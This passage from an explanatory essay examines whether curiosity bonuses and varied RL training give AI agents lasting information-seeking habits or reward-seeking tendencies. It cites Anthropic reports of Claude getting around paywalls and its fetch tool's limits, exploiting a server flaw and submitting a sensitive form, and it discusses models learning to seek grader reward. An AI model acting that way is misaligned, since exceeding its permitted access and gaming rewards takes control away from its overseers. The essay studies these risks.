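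Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes less serious behaviour on real websites, mostly working around restrictions. In some cases Claude did this to obtain information. It reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. In other cases it exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server or submitted a sensitive form. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, but it still cut off web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

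These incidents are evidence against the idea that removing a bonus removes the risk. If Claude's training included a novelty reward, taking it out would still leave the model with a task that the forbidden data could help it finish. The incidents don't show that Claude values information for its own sake, because a model that needs data for a task has a reason to get past a paywall whether or not it finds the data interesting. They also can't show what task-only training produces, because Anthropic doesn't publish the full set of rewards it uses.

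### Habits that outlast their use

Curiosity might also return after designers have removed the bonus, or appear in an agent that never had one, but probably not because the agent chose it. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that already investigates whatever is useful has no reason to give itself a love of discovery. They compare doing so to taking a pill that makes opening car doors delightful, which wouldn't help a person buy groceries and might lead to hours of opening and closing the door.

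Training is a likelier route. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants its code to use memory elegantly because training built in that instinct to serve another goal, which the AI has since outgrown. They concede that useful strategies may get mixed into what language models ultimately want, and this could happen to curiosity in the same way.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, worked out how reinforcement learning can spread a trait that nobody rewards. They score each of a model's outputs for the trait and call this score s. They then let ω be the factor by which one training update changes the output's probability. If an output's score stays the same from one update to the next, then

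change in the average level of the trait = Cov(ω, s)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to become more likely. Biologists call the general version the Price equation and use it to describe natural selection.

Suppose a model looks around before acting in 20 of 100 runs. It succeeds in 15 of those 20 and in 35 of the other 80. An update then makes each successful run 1.2 times as likely and each failed run 0.8 times as likely. The share of runs in which the model looks around rises from 20 per cent to (15 × 1.2 + 5 × 0.8)/100, or 22 per cent. The calculation is the same whether looking around caused the successes or only tended to accompany them.

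Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from the user, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a test. The equation closely tracked the change.

The model learned to follow hints in training, where this was useful, and kept doing so in the test, where it was harmful. Task reward alone can therefore create a habit that persists where it no longer helps. This doesn't mean the model wanted to follow hints, because the test prompts looked like the training prompts and it may have had no way to recognise a bad hint except by doing the arithmetic.

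By the same equation, a habit of seeking information should grow if it tends to accompany success and shrink if it tends to accompany failure. In LaMer, training on linked attempts strengthened exploration, while Ye and colleagues found that training on single tasks weakened it.

### Whether varied training makes this more likely

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, also analyses why traits spread during reinforcement learning. Its framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that, even if the designers intended something else.

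Variety in the training environments could matter because it limits how often a model practices a trick that works in only one of them. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 runs. If the runs are split evenly among ten environments, it can practice such a trick in 1,000 runs. If they are split among 1,000 environments, it can practice the trick in only ten. It can practice a strategy that works everywhere in all 10,000 runs either way, so that strategy can start out much rarer than the local tricks and still become more common than them. A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to a similar hypothesis, that even reward-seeking that is very rare at the start comes to dominate if the training is varied enough.

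Looking for information also works in many environments, so the same argument may apply to it. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* makes the general point that a model is more likely to learn simple mechanisms that are useful throughout its training. Varied tasks are one of the main replacements for a bonus, and the variety that taught AdA to explore could also make information-seeking a very general habit.

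However, the prediction is about how common a strategy becomes, not whether the agent values it for itself. Reinforcement learning also may not make every model more reward-seeking. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test that takes versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and uses invented documents to teach each one that its grader wants one thing and another authority, such as its users, wants something else. They found that more training made the model more likely to do what the grader wanted. The pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect.

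Later training may also remove an unwanted drive. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* suggests that training on chosen examples could weaken a tendency to seek power while preserving the model's general abilities. If so, developers might be able to weaken an unwanted drive to seek novelty in the same way.

### Telling a habit from a goal

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether a trained language model's curiosity is terminal or only instrumental. Both kinds produce the same behaviour whenever information is useful, so a test has to offer the agent useless information and check whether it still gives something up to get it.

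The two doors from earlier could be used to test whether an agent's curiosity is purely instrumental. Suppose the agent already knows which door hides the 10 points, but it can still give up 1 point to read the sign. If its curiosity is purely instrumental, it will ignore the sign. If it keeps reading the sign, and clearly understands that doing so won't help it, then it either wants to know what the sign says or just has a habit of reading signs.

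The idea of a cognitive pattern, from *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026), helps distinguish a habit from a goal. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside an AI that affects its actions, and it can gain or lose influence during training. A pattern such as "when there is a sign, read it" needs a sign to trigger it. To test for something more like a goal, researchers could cover the sign and offer the same useless fact through an unfamiliar sequence of buttons. A desire for the fact might lead the agent to press the buttons, whereas a habit of reading signs wouldn't.

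Reading the model's reasoning may not settle the question. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tries to solve a similar problem, separating instrumental from terminal reward-seeking. The model it studies reasons at such length about what its testers really want, and what they want it to think they want, that its reasoning supports almost any interpretation. Apollo Research and OpenAI's method may work better because it involves changing the model's beliefs and then observing its choices. Researchers could adapt it by teaching one copy of a model that exploring affects its reward and another that it doesn't.

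The closest existing evidence comes from the small agents in HyperX. After the bonus had faded, they no longer lingered on the mountain top but still wandered in the treasure rooms, where wandering carried no penalty. The Price equation would predict both results if the bonus had left behind a habit of moving around. Selection removes a habit that lowers reward, but a habit that doesn't affect reward has zero covariance with it and can survive indefinitely. Poor training could also explain the wandering.

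### Whether a small or temporary bonus is already safe

Designers can reply that the bonus was never much of a risk, because they can limit its size and remove it before training ends. The bonus in CDE, for instance, can never make a wrong answer earn more than a correct one. With such a limit, this is a good reply for a model that solves mathematics problems, because an unusual proof doesn't hurt anyone.

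Limiting the bonus at each step is a less convincing safeguard for an agent that acts in the world over a long period, because many small bonuses can still add up to more than the reward for finishing the task. Designers would have to limit the total bonus over the whole task, or reward each discovery only once.

Limiting the bonus also protects only what the task reward includes. In the house with two exits, no positive bonus is small enough to be safe. But if the route that burned the man were slightly faster and the reward favoured speed, an agent with no bonus would choose it too. The underlying fault is that the reward doesn't penalise burns, and the bonus is one of many things that could expose it.

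Removing the bonus early helps more, because more training remains to weaken the habit wherever it lowers reward. It also avoids the problem in Cohen and colleagues' theorem if the agent stops exploring, but the agent then has no guarantee of finding the best policy. An agent that keeps learning after release with the bonus still in place never has a period of training on task reward alone.
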